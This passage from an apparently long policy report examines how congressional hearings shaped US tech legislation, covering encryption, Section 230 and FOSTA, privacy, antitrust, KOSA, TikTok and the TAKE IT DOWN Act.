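Landau told the committee in 2016 that the 1994 wiretap act was "a security nightmare" because anyone who could reach the opening it required for the police could also use it. In the fall of 2024, news organizations reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Federal officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, although the FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for the kind that companies can open under a warrant.

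The intrusions gave the researchers a real example to cite, but they have not led to a law. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the 1994 act required carriers to secure their networks, then reversed that ruling in November. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would instead establish best practices and independent certification.

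In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had made the demand Congress had avoided, secretly ordering Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple withdrew the feature from its British customers. On June 5, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the order and on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets approved foreign governments request data directly from American companies. All four witnesses, including Landau, said the act did not protect Americans well enough, according to Privacy Daily's *Raskin, Biggs Ask DOJ to Protect US Encryption Against UK Orders* (2025). Gregory Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology testified that Britain had made more than 20,000 requests under the act, while the United States had made 63 in the same period, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers warn that UK’s Apple backdoor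 demand ‘sets a dangerous precedent’* (2025). Wyden had already drafted a change to the act so that American companies would not have to weaken their security for a foreign government.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand the witnesses had opposed. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain then issued a narrower order covering only its own users, which Apple is challenging. The hearing added to the pressure on Britain, but Gabbard had criticized the original order months earlier, and the administration was already negotiating.

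British secrecy law has also limited what Congress can learn. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the British tribunal hearing the case that Apple was allowed to brief the vice president and the attorney general, but not Congress (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). The tribunal confirmed in November that the British government had ordered Apple to provide a backdoor to encryption (Nerozzi, 2026).

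### The STOP CSAM Act

The STOP CSAM Act, the bill closest to passage in December 2026, would let victims sue online services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or help people exploit children. Like the EARN IT Act, it would change companies' legal risk without ordering them to change their encryption. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2025. In July 2026 its sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to his office's *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

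The dispute over encryption centers on the word "recklessly". A service with end-to-end encryption cannot see what its users send, and a victim could argue that choosing that design was reckless. According to the anoni.net digest *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), the June text would not let a court hold a company liable solely because it used encryption, lacked the keys or declined to weaken its product. A plaintiff could still use those facts as evidence of intent. A company could also defend itself by proving at trial that it could not remove the material without compromising its encryption.

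The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects both to the bill and to passing it inside a defense bill, which would sharply limit debate (Mullin 2026, *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*). The group thinks the bill's legal defense would come too late for small services, which might drop encryption to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. More than 100 organizations that fight child exploitation and trafficking urged congressional leaders in October to keep the measure in the defense bill. At a November 17 Senate hearing on the gaming platform Roblox, Richard Durbin, the measure's lead Democratic sponsor, called for passing the defense bill before the session ended (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

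The House's version of the defense bill does not contain the measure. As of December 5, the two chambers had not published their negotiated text, and a vote was likely the following week.

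## Social media from 2017 to 2022

Section 230, a 1996 provision, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Congress first cut it back in 2018, over sex trafficking. In the same period, committees questioned technology companies about Russian election interference, privacy and market power. Those three inquiries produced only one statute, a modest one on merger fees and antitrust lawsuits. The STOP CSAM Act, as introduced in 2025, would make an exception to Section 230, according to Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (2025).

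### Section 230

In the early 1990s an online service could make its legal position worse by removing offensive posts. A federal court ruled in 1991 that CompuServe, which did not review what its users wrote, was like a bookstore and could not be liable for a libel it knew nothing about. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which advertised itself as family-friendly and removed some posts, was more like a newspaper and could be liable for anything its users posted. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 in response.

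Under Section 230, a service does not count as the publisher of what someone else posts, so a person libeled by a Twitter user can sue the user but not Twitter. A service may also remove material it considers objectionable if it acts in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that the protection does not cover content the service helped develop. The law has never blocked federal criminal charges, but before 2018 it blocked conflicting state charges and most private lawsuits, including those over sex trafficking.

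### Sex trafficking and FOSTA

The classified-advertising site Backpage.com took about 80 percent of U.S. spending on online sex ads in 2013. Its advertisers included adults looking for clients and traffickers selling children. Three young women whom traffickers had sold through the site at 15 sued the company, but in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected it. In August 2017 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against its executives for the same reason.

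A Senate subcommittee led by Rob Portman and Claire McCaskill began investigating Backpage in 2015. When the company defied a subpoena, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce it in court, its first such action in more than 20 years. The documents the subcommittee obtained showed that from 2010 Backpage had used a filter to delete words such as "Lolita" and "little girl" from ads before publishing them. Backpage closed its adult section within hours of the staff report's release, the day before the hearing recorded in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Backpage.com's Knowing Facilitation of Online Sex Trafficking* (2017). McCaskill said at the hearing that investigations were sometimes "more powerful than a piece of legislation", but sex ads soon moved to other parts of the site.

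Portman and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA) in August 2017. The Commerce Committee's hearing on September 19 is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1693, The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act of 2017* (2019). The main requests and warnings were:

- Yvonne Ambrose asked senators to amend Section 230. A man who found her 16-year-old daughter, Desiree, through a Backpage ad had murdered the girl on Christmas Eve 2016.
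- Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, wanted state prosecutors to be able to charge websites. He supported the bill but would have extended that power to other crimes, such as child pornography.
- Abigail Slater spoke for the Internet Association, whose members included Facebook, Google and Amazon. Her group shared the bill's aims but thought the text could lead companies to monitor less, according to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*.
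- Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said the bill would bring back the problem that Section 230 had solved, because a site that looked for trafficking ads and missed some could be liable. He pointed out that a 2015 law already made it a federal crime to advertise trafficking victims, and he asked Congress to wait for the results of a grand jury investigation of Backpage in Phoenix.

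No sex worker testified at the September hearing. Representative Ro Khanna, who voted against the final bill, later complained that Congress had not heard how the bill would affect sex workers.

The companies later dropped their opposition. In August the Internet Association had called the bill "overly broad" in its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act*. The day after Slater testified, it reported signs of compromise, and in early November it endorsed a revised text. *The politics of Section 230 reform*, a Brookings history of the law, connects the reversal to a different set of hearings, held days before the endorsement. At those hearings, senators berated lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter over Russian interference, and John Cornyn of Texas asked all three companies to keep working on the trafficking bill. The *New York Times* reported that Facebook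 changed course after the hearings. The companies had also obtained changes to the text, so the hearings may have hastened a deal that was already likely.

The Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote on November 8, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. Congress combined it with a House bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which gave the law its usual name. The House passed it 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, with Wyden and Rand Paul opposed. The law did four main things:

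- It made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The penalty is up to 25 years in prison if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contributes to trafficking.
- It defined taking part in a trafficking venture to include knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating trafficking.
- It allowed victims to sue websites under federal trafficking law despite Section 230.
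- It let states prosecute websites for conduct that would break the federal laws, and let state attorneys general sue on behalf of residents.

Ambrose and Becerra got much of what they asked for, but the sponsors had already written it into the bill, and Becerra's broader request failed. The investigation deserves more credit, since the subpoenaed documents gave senators detailed evidence of what Backpage had done. Court decisions also added to the pressure for legislation, because judges had said that only Congress could change the result.

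Congress rejected Goldman's argument, but events supported part of it. Federal agents seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA, and prosecutors charged its executives under older laws. His prediction that many sites would stop moderating was less accurate. A few replacement sites announced that they reviewed nothing, but most American companies removed more content. Craigslist, for example, closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote.

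Congress had ordered a review of the new law after three years. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the provision with the 25-year penalty, against the owner of CityXGuide.com. They had not sought restitution for victims under it. One person had sued for damages under the same part of the law, and a court dismissed the suit. Justice Department officials said the law was new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked. The exception to Section 230 made it possible for victims to sue under the older trafficking statute. Plaintiffs have gradually begun to bring those lawsuits, which the audit did not cover.

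Critics point to evidence that sex workers became less safe. In a 2018 survey by COYOTE-RI, an advocacy group, 60 percent of sex workers said they had taken less safe clients because of the law, and the share who could screen clients fell from 92 to 63 percent. Police in three cities recorded more prostitution arrests that year, which suggests that more sex workers were working on the street. A 2019 study by the economists Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp found that when Craigslist opened an erotic-services section in a city, killings of women there fell by as much as 10 to 17 percent.

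The surveys reached people whom advocacy groups could find, and the homicide study covers events a decade before FOSTA. The GAO warned that nobody can separate the law's effect on the market from that of the Backpage seizure. But Craigslist cited the law as its reason for closing its personals section, so FOSTA probably caused some of the harm.

Supporters had promised that the law would help the police, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). McCaskill answered critics that there was "no evidence to say that this bill didn't do its job", and Ann Wagner, the House sponsor, said it had profoundly affected the illegal trade. Although fewer prosecutions could mean that the law frightened operators away, the GAO found that many sites had moved abroad and that buyers and sellers had spread out across others. The FBI found it harder to locate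 victims afterward, partly because Backpage had usually answered legal requests.

### Election interference

In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought about 3,000 ads, for roughly $100,000, around the 2016 election. American law required political ads on television and radio to name their sponsors and stations to keep public records of them, but it had no comparable rules for online ads. On October 19, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act. It would have extended the disclosure rules to online ads and required large platforms to keep a public file on anyone who spent more than $500 a year on political ads.

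Lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter testified before three committees on October 31 and November 1. Facebook estimated that 126 million people might have seen Russian posts. Klobuchar asked the companies to support her bill, and their lawyers offered to work with her without endorsing it. Facebook and Twitter endorsed it the following April, around the time of Mark Zuckerberg's first testimony to Congress. The Senate never voted on the bill. House Democrats put similar rules into larger election bills that passed the House in 2019 and 2021. Those bills also contained campaign-finance and voting provisions that Republicans opposed, and neither passed the Senate.

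The companies built much of what the bill would have required. Twitter and Facebook announced plans for public advertising archives in the week before the hearings, and they and Google opened archives between May and August 2018. They were preparing for both the hearings and the bill, so the prospect of questioning probably had more effect than anything a witness said. Companies later made a habit of timing policy announcements to hearings, as Axios' *What the Big Tech hearings really accomplished* reported in April 2021.

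The archives remained voluntary, so each company decided which ads counted as political and could later change that decision. Twitter stopped taking most political ads in 2019. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting its ads to study them, saying their method broke its privacy rules.

### Privacy

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for the Trump campaign, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. A researcher had collected the data through a personality quiz that also gathered information about quiz-takers' friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million users were affected.

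Zuckerberg spent about ten hours over two days answering questions from nearly 100 members of Congress. He apologized, and on the second day he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that some regulation was inevitable, but he proposed no bill. John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, told him that the passage of FOSTA "should be a wake-up call for the tech community".

The main penalty came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. In 2012 Facebook had settled a privacy case by accepting an order not to mislead users about who could see their data. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek large civil penalties when a company breaks such an order. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and to have Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. The commission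 approved the settlement 3 to 2, and both dissenters thought it too lenient.

The hearings cannot have started the FTC's case against Facebook, because the agency confirmed its investigation two weeks before Zuckerberg testified. They may have made a small settlement harder to defend. Zuckerberg told senators that he did not believe the company had violated the FTC's 2012 order, and the FTC later alleged that it had.

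Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for specific purposes, let people see and delete their records, and banned advertising targeted at users under 17. In a compromise, Republicans accepted a limited right for individuals to sue, and Democrats agreed to preempt most state privacy laws. A House subcommittee heard testimony on the draft in June, and on July 20 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2.

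Both votes against the federal bill came from California Democrats, whose state had passed its own privacy law in 2018. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said in September that the bill did not guarantee Californians the same protection as the state law, and she did not bring it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, considered its enforcement provisions too weak.

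### Market power

The House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, chaired by David Cicilline of Rhode Island, opened an investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in June 2019. It gathered about 1.3 million documents. On July 29, 2020, the four chief executives testified by video. Members showed Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook his 2012 emails, in which he had discussed buying Instagram partly to neutralize a competitor. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said he could not guarantee that employees had never broken a policy against using independent sellers' data to develop Amazon's own products.

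The executives defended their companies and did not ask for legislation. Smaller businesses and academics did, in testimony at other hearings or in answers to the subcommittee's questions. In October the Democratic staff issued a report of about 450 pages that recommended breaking up some businesses, banning platforms from favoring their own products, and giving the antitrust agencies more money. In June 2021 the full committee approved six bills based on that work. The table lists them by the number of votes in favor.

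| House bill, June 2021 | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act | Let states keep their antitrust suits in the court they chose | 34–7 |
| Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act | Raise the fees for reviewing large mergers and authorize more money for the agencies | 29–12 |
| ACCESS Act | Make large platforms let users move their data and connect with rival services | 25–19 |
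| American Choice and Innovation Online Act | Ban large platforms from favoring their own products | 24–20 |
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Block most purchases of competitors by large platforms | 23–18 |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Force large platforms to give up businesses that create conflicts of interest | 21–20 |

The House combined the first two with a rule on disclosing foreign subsidies and passed the package 242 to 184 in September 2022. Congress then put it into the year-end spending law, which President Biden signed on December 29. The fee for the largest mergers rose from $280,000 to $2.25 million, and the fee for the smallest fell. The investigation helped build support for the package, but Klobuchar had proposed raising merger fees before it began.

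The other four House bills never reached the floor. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its version of the self-preferencing ban 16 to 6 in January 2022, but Senate leaders did not schedule a vote. Its Republican sponsor, Charles Grassley, now chairs that committee. He and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in June 2026, and industry groups opposed it again, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

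The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and won a 2024 ruling that its search business was an illegal monopoly. The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost at trial in 2025. Both agencies had opened their inquiries by the summer of 2019, so the House investigation ran alongside them, but it made some of the evidence public before the agencies filed their complaints.

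### Why the narrow measures passed

The merger package required no platform to change its products. The costs fell on companies making very large acquisitions, and the money supported agencies that both parties wanted to be able to enforce the law. The text also fitted easily into a must-pass spending bill, so it never needed 60 Senate votes of its own.

FOSTA did change what websites were liable for, but it concerned a crime nobody would defend and a company whose conduct the Senate had already exposed. Large companies could also tolerate the change. Brookings points out that Facebook had money for moderators and lawyers that smaller sites did not. Much of the burden fell on small services and sex workers, who had little influence in Congress.

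Members introduced more than 25 broader bills to change or repeal Section 230 in 2019 and 2020, but none became law. Many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more falsehoods and extremist material, while many Republicans thought platforms already removed too many conservative posts. *Congress can't get its act together on Big Tech* (Carpenter, 2021) describes a five-hour House hearing that included both complaints. Increasing companies' liability for posts would probably have led them to remove more, the opposite of what those Republicans wanted.

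The 53–2 vote on the privacy bill shows that the parties could agree on its substance. The bill failed over preemption and enforcement, and hearings could not have given California's members a reason to weaken their own state's law. The antitrust bills started with less support, and the companies spent heavily to defeat them. Some Democratic senators also feared that banning platforms from discriminating against other businesses would let those businesses sue when a platform removed hateful content.

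### What members learned

At Zuckerberg's first hearing, Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook made money when its users paid nothing. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The exchange became shorthand for how little Congress understood. Three years later, Matt Perault, a former Facebook policy director then at Duke University, told Axios that members had moved on to detailed questions about mergers and APIs, which let other companies' software exchange data with a platform. He credited the change to extensive research and preparation.

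The improvement was uneven. When a Senate subcommittee questioned company officials about recommendation algorithms in April 2021, its chair, Chris Coons, said the subcommittee was not considering legislation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Congress fails to grapple with social-networking algorithms* (2021) reports that Joan Donovan, a Harvard researcher on the panel, thought senators should have pressed the companies on how they decide what to distribute. House members asked better questions in their antitrust investigation because their staff had spent a year collecting documents.

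Better questions put useful evidence on the record, and aides told Axios that repeated hearings had made members more willing to legislate on Section 230. That willingness did not lead to laws because members, though they understood the issues well enough, still disagreed about state law, political speech and the power of large companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* (2025) still lists as an option for Congress asking companies to change their practices, at oversight hearings or by letter, and notes that the companies might not do enough.

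Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, told Axios that the hearings had become "a waste of time" because members gained politically by berating executives and proposing bills that had no chance of passing. Adam Kinzinger, a Republican from Illinois, said at the House hearing in December 2021, "We hold hearings, we warn of major legislation and regulatory changes, and nothing gives." The witnesses that day included Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee whose leaked documents had shifted attention to children's safety.

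## Social media, children's safety, TikTok and intimate images

Haugen's documents helped inspire the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators introduced in February 2022 but which had not become law by early December 2026. Congress has passed three narrower internet measures more quickly. In 1998 it restricted the collection of data from children under 13. In 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and in 2025 it ordered websites to remove intimate images published without consent.

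### The 1998 children's privacy law

In the mid-1990s many children's websites used games and contests to collect names, addresses and other personal details. The Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, described the practice in a 1996 report. The group's successor, CDD, credits the report with building support at the FTC and in Congress for a law, on its page *Web of Deception*.

The FTC then surveyed about 1,400 websites and reported to Congress in June 1998. One commissioner told a subcommittee that 89 percent of the 212 children's sites surveyed collected personal information from children, apparently without asking parents first. In July the FTC (1998) testified that effective self-regulation had not yet emerged and gave lawmakers a model for a children's law.

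Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain introduced a bill on July 17, 1998. According to ProPublica's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998*, it would have directed the FTC to write rules on data from children under 16 and to require a parent's consent for those under 13. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on September 23, where FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky supported it. Congress put the measure into the omnibus spending act for 1999, and President Clinton signed it on October 21, four weeks after the hearing. The enacted law covers only children under 13. Sites aimed at them must post a privacy notice, get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's data, and let parents review the data they have collected.

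Several things made this speed possible. The FTC had counted the offending sites and wanted to police them. Few companies in 1998 depended on children's data, and the law let industry groups propose their own compliance programs for the FTC's approval. Congress left the details to the agency, whose rules took effect in April 2000. Because the measure was part of the spending bill, it also didn't need separate time on the Senate floor.

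In May 2000 the FTC reported that self-regulation was failing adults too and asked for a general privacy law. FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* says most members of the Senate Commerce Committee were interested in some kind of action, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law. The FTC had brought the same kind of evidence as before, but such a law would have affected nearly every company that did business online.

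The FTC deserves much of the credit for the 1998 act, because its report came before the bill and the act contains the consent rule the agency wanted. The September hearing probably mattered less, since the sponsors had already written the bill.

### Haugen's testimony

Frances Haugen had been a product manager at Facebook, working on misinformation and then counterespionage. She copied internal documents and gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram later that month, before she revealed her name.

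On September 30 Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's research on teenagers was "not a bombshell". Haugen testified to the same subcommittee five days later. The hearing transcript, *Protecting Kids Online* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), shows how the documents changed the questioning. Senator Marsha Blackburn read out Facebook's own finding that 66 percent of teenage girls and 40 percent of teenage boys on Instagram experienced negative social comparison. Haugen added that 5 to 6 percent of 14-year-olds told Facebook's researchers both that they could not control their use and that it was harming their health or schoolwork.

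She mainly criticized engagement-based ranking, in which software prioritizes posts likely to draw a click, comment or share. Posts that provoke strong reactions do well under this system. By her account, Facebook's own tests confirmed that it could lead a young user from healthy recipes to material promoting anorexia. She also said that in April 2020 staff showed Mark Zuckerberg ways to make the platform less prone to spreading such posts, and that he refused to adopt one of them if it would reduce the company's main measure of engagement. When a senator asked why, she suggested that employees' bonuses depended on the measure, but said this was her interpretation.

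She was equally plain that she had not worked on advertising approval, the sale of user data or the company's rules for keeping data. She could mostly offer inferences on those subjects.

Her requests were more specific than those of most witnesses:

- Full access to company data for researchers whom Facebook does not direct. In her written statement, Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, called this a "critical starting point" for regulation and compared the existing system to regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway.
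- A change to Section 230 that would make companies liable for their ranking decisions.
- A federal oversight body, where people who had worked inside social media companies could help regulators understand them.

Senators told Frances Haugen that they were ready to act. Amy Klobuchar called her the catalyst for that action and said Congress had passed nothing because industry lobbyists were around every corner of the building. Four months later, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and Marsha Blackburn, its senior Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

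KOSA would let minors switch off personalized recommendations, which addresses her complaint about ranking, but it would not create a new agency or make her proposed change to Section 230. The bill's first version would have given approved researchers access to platform data, the measure she had described as the starting point. In later versions, the sponsors replaced this with studies by the National Academies.

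### The Kids Online Safety Act

The bill's central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, including certain mental health disorders, substance abuse and sexual exploitation. Other provisions would set young users' accounts to the most protective settings and let them turn off features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. According to CT Mirror (2026), the bill covers online games, messaging and video streaming as well as social media.

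Parents whose children had died became the main advocates for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). In February 2023 Kristin Bride told the Senate Judiciary Committee about her 16-year-old son, who killed himself after anonymous users harassed him through an app connected to Snapchat. She asked senators to pass the bill.

The same committee questioned five chief executives on January 31, 2024, after subpoenaing three of them, the heads of Snap, X and Discord. Zuckerberg of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok came without subpoenas. Parents sat behind the executives holding photographs of their children. Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologize, and he turned around and told the families he was sorry for what they had been through. Blumenthal's exchange with the executives was more useful for the bill, because he asked each of them whether they supported it. Evan Spiegel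 of Snap, which had endorsed it days earlier, and Linda Yaccarino of X said they did. The others would not support it as written.

Two weeks later the sponsors released a revised text with the support of more than 60 senators. It took enforcement of the duty of care away from state attorneys general and left it to the FTC. Some LGBTQ groups had feared that officials in conservative states would use the duty to suppress material for gay and transgender teenagers, and several dropped their opposition after the revision. The hearing may have brought in some sponsors, but the revision probably did more to win support because it answered a specific objection.

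On July 30, 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass KOSA together with an update of the 1998 privacy law. In September a House committee approved a weaker version, but House leaders, citing concerns about free speech, did not bring it to a vote. The bill expired with that Congress.

Opponents make two main arguments under the First Amendment. The first is that a company liable for harms such as depression or eating disorders may remove lawful discussion of those subjects, including posts that help people, to avoid liability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology also argue that services would have to check every user's age to know which users were minors. Blumenthal answers that the duty concerns product design and would not let officials sue over speech. But a recommendation system chooses which posts a user sees, and courts have not settled how much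 of that choice is design and how much is speech.

House Republicans rewrote the bill at least three times in two years to satisfy their members and prepare it for court challenges, according to The Washington Times (2026). On June 29, 2026, the House passed the rewritten bill 267 to 117 as part of a larger package called the KIDS Act. The rewritten bill requires "reasonable policies" against threats of violence, sexual exploitation and sales of drugs and alcohol, but it has no duty of care.

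Preemption had been a second obstacle. The package passed committee in March on a party-line vote. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated a change that lets states pass stricter laws, including laws with a duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reports that the White House offered in June to support KOSA and two other measures if Congress would block state laws on AI. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that White House factions disagreed about how many state laws a deal should override.

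The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA by voice vote on August 5, 2026. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version. By early December the full Senate had not voted, and both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the two chambers agree first.

### The states' case against Meta

State governments also used Haugen's documents, and achieved more with them. The day before she testified, 52 attorneys general sent the subcommittee a letter about children's safety. Their investigation followed the 2021 newspaper stories, according to Education Week (2026). Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed features to keep children using its apps compulsively and had lied about the risks.

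Trial began on August 18, 2026, and the parties announced a proposed settlement eight days later. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the agreement needed a judge's approval. Its terms resemble much of KOSA, and some go further:

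- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one.
- Meta must hide like counts from minors and offer them a feed without personalized recommendations.
- An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

The auditor is closer to the outside scrutiny Haugen requested than anything Congress has passed, although it answers to prosecutors, not researchers. The settlement binds only Meta, but the daily limit drops to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, which gives Meta a reason to want its competitors to join.

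The settlement cannot be credited to Haugen's testimony alone, because the newspaper had published the main findings before she spoke and the states obtained far more evidence through their lawsuit. But her documents were probably indispensable, because Facebook had not disclosed this research when Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote to ask about it two months before the hearing.

### TikTok

The case against TikTok rested on Chinese law, which can compel companies to help the state's intelligence services. American officials feared that Beijing could obtain data on about 170 million American users from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or influence what those users saw. President Trump tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, but federal judges blocked him, partly because the emergency law he relied on protects the exchange of information. A lasting ban therefore seemed to require an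 act of Congress.

Chew testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee for about five hours on March 23, 2023. He described a plan to store American data on servers run by Oracle, a US company, and said the Chinese government had never asked for the data. Members of both parties did not believe him, and he failed to persuade Congress to accept the plan. ByteDance had admitted three months earlier that employees had looked up journalists' data while hunting for the source of a leak, and on the morning of the hearing China's commerce ministry said it would oppose a forced sale. But no ban followed for a year. The main Senate bill would have given the Commerce Department power over many kinds of foreign technology, and critics in both parties thought it too broad.

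Representatives Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a narrower bill on March 5, 2024. It named ByteDance and TikTok and barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app unless ByteDance sold it. Two days later the Energy and Commerce Committee heard from officials at the FBI, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies in a classified session. The committee approved the bill that afternoon, 50 to 0.

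On the day of the vote, TikTok sent users a message urging them to call Congress, and the calls, some from children, overwhelmed members' offices. This unintentionally gave the vote some help, because several members saw the campaign as a demonstration of the influence they were worried about.

The House passed the bill 352 to 65 on March 13. The Senate was slow to take it up, so Speaker Mike Johnson added it to a package of aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The new version extended the deadline for a sale from about six months to nine. The House approved that part of the package 360 to 58 on April 20, and the Senate passed the whole package 79 to 18 three days later. President Biden signed it on April 24.

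Nobody outside the room can check how much the officials' evidence contributed. After a later briefing for the whole House, Representative Sara Jacobs of California said that nothing she had heard was unique to TikTok. Blumenthal and Blackburn were alarmed by a Senate briefing and asked the agencies to declassify its contents. Other pressures were also strong. Some members objected to what TikTok was showing Americans about the war in Gaza, and many senators would have voted for the aid package regardless of its TikTok provisions.

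The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025. It accepted that the law raised First Amendment questions but found that the danger to Americans' data justified it. The Court declined to consider classified evidence the government had submitted, so the law had to be defended on the public record, including the House committee's report, even if the secret session had helped win votes.

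The law then went unenforced for a year. TikTok shut down in the United States on the night of January 18 and returned the next day, after Trump promised not to penalize the companies that carried it. The statute allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump, who by then liked the app, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days and renewed the order through the year.

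A joint venture took over TikTok's American business when a sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each held 15 percent. ByteDance kept just under the 20 percent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled, and licensed its recommendation software to the new owners. The statute forbids cooperation with ByteDance on that software after a sale, and critics in Congress questioned whether the deal complies. The officials and their allies in Congress got a change of ownership, though a later president decided how complete it would be.

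### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a boy at a high school in Aledo, Texas, used an AI program to turn ordinary photographs of girls into realistic nude images and circulated them on Snapchat. Elliston Berry, who was 14, was one of the girls. Her mother spent months trying to get the images removed, and Snapchat acted after Senator Ted Cruz's office called the company.

Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Berry and her mother testified at a hearing Cruz held in Dallas that month. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote that December and again in February 2025. Melania Trump then took up the cause, and President Trump praised the bill in an address to Congress that Berry attended. The House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

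The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether they are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The act also requires websites and apps that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this requirement. A platform does not have to search for images that nobody has reported, and it is not liable if it removes lawful material in good faith. Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google all supported the act.

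Digital-rights groups objected that people could use the process to remove lawful images, since the act has no penalty for a false request and the 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check requests. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for years to outlaw this kind of abuse, supported the criminal provision but, for the same reason, opposed the removal rule.

The criminal provision took effect immediately, and prosecutors won their first conviction in 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to offenses that included making and publishing AI-generated sexual images. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up their removal systems. Those systems have been subject to enforcement for little more than six months, which is too short to tell whether victims now get images removed faster or how often the process removes lawful material.

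### Insiders, officials and victims

The table applies the tests of timing, content and competing pressures to the witnesses in these three disputes.

| Witness | Timing | Match with the request | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, an insider with documents | Four months before KOSA; no statute after five years | Partial: the bill limits ranking but omits her oversight body | Earlier news stories, state investigations, parents |
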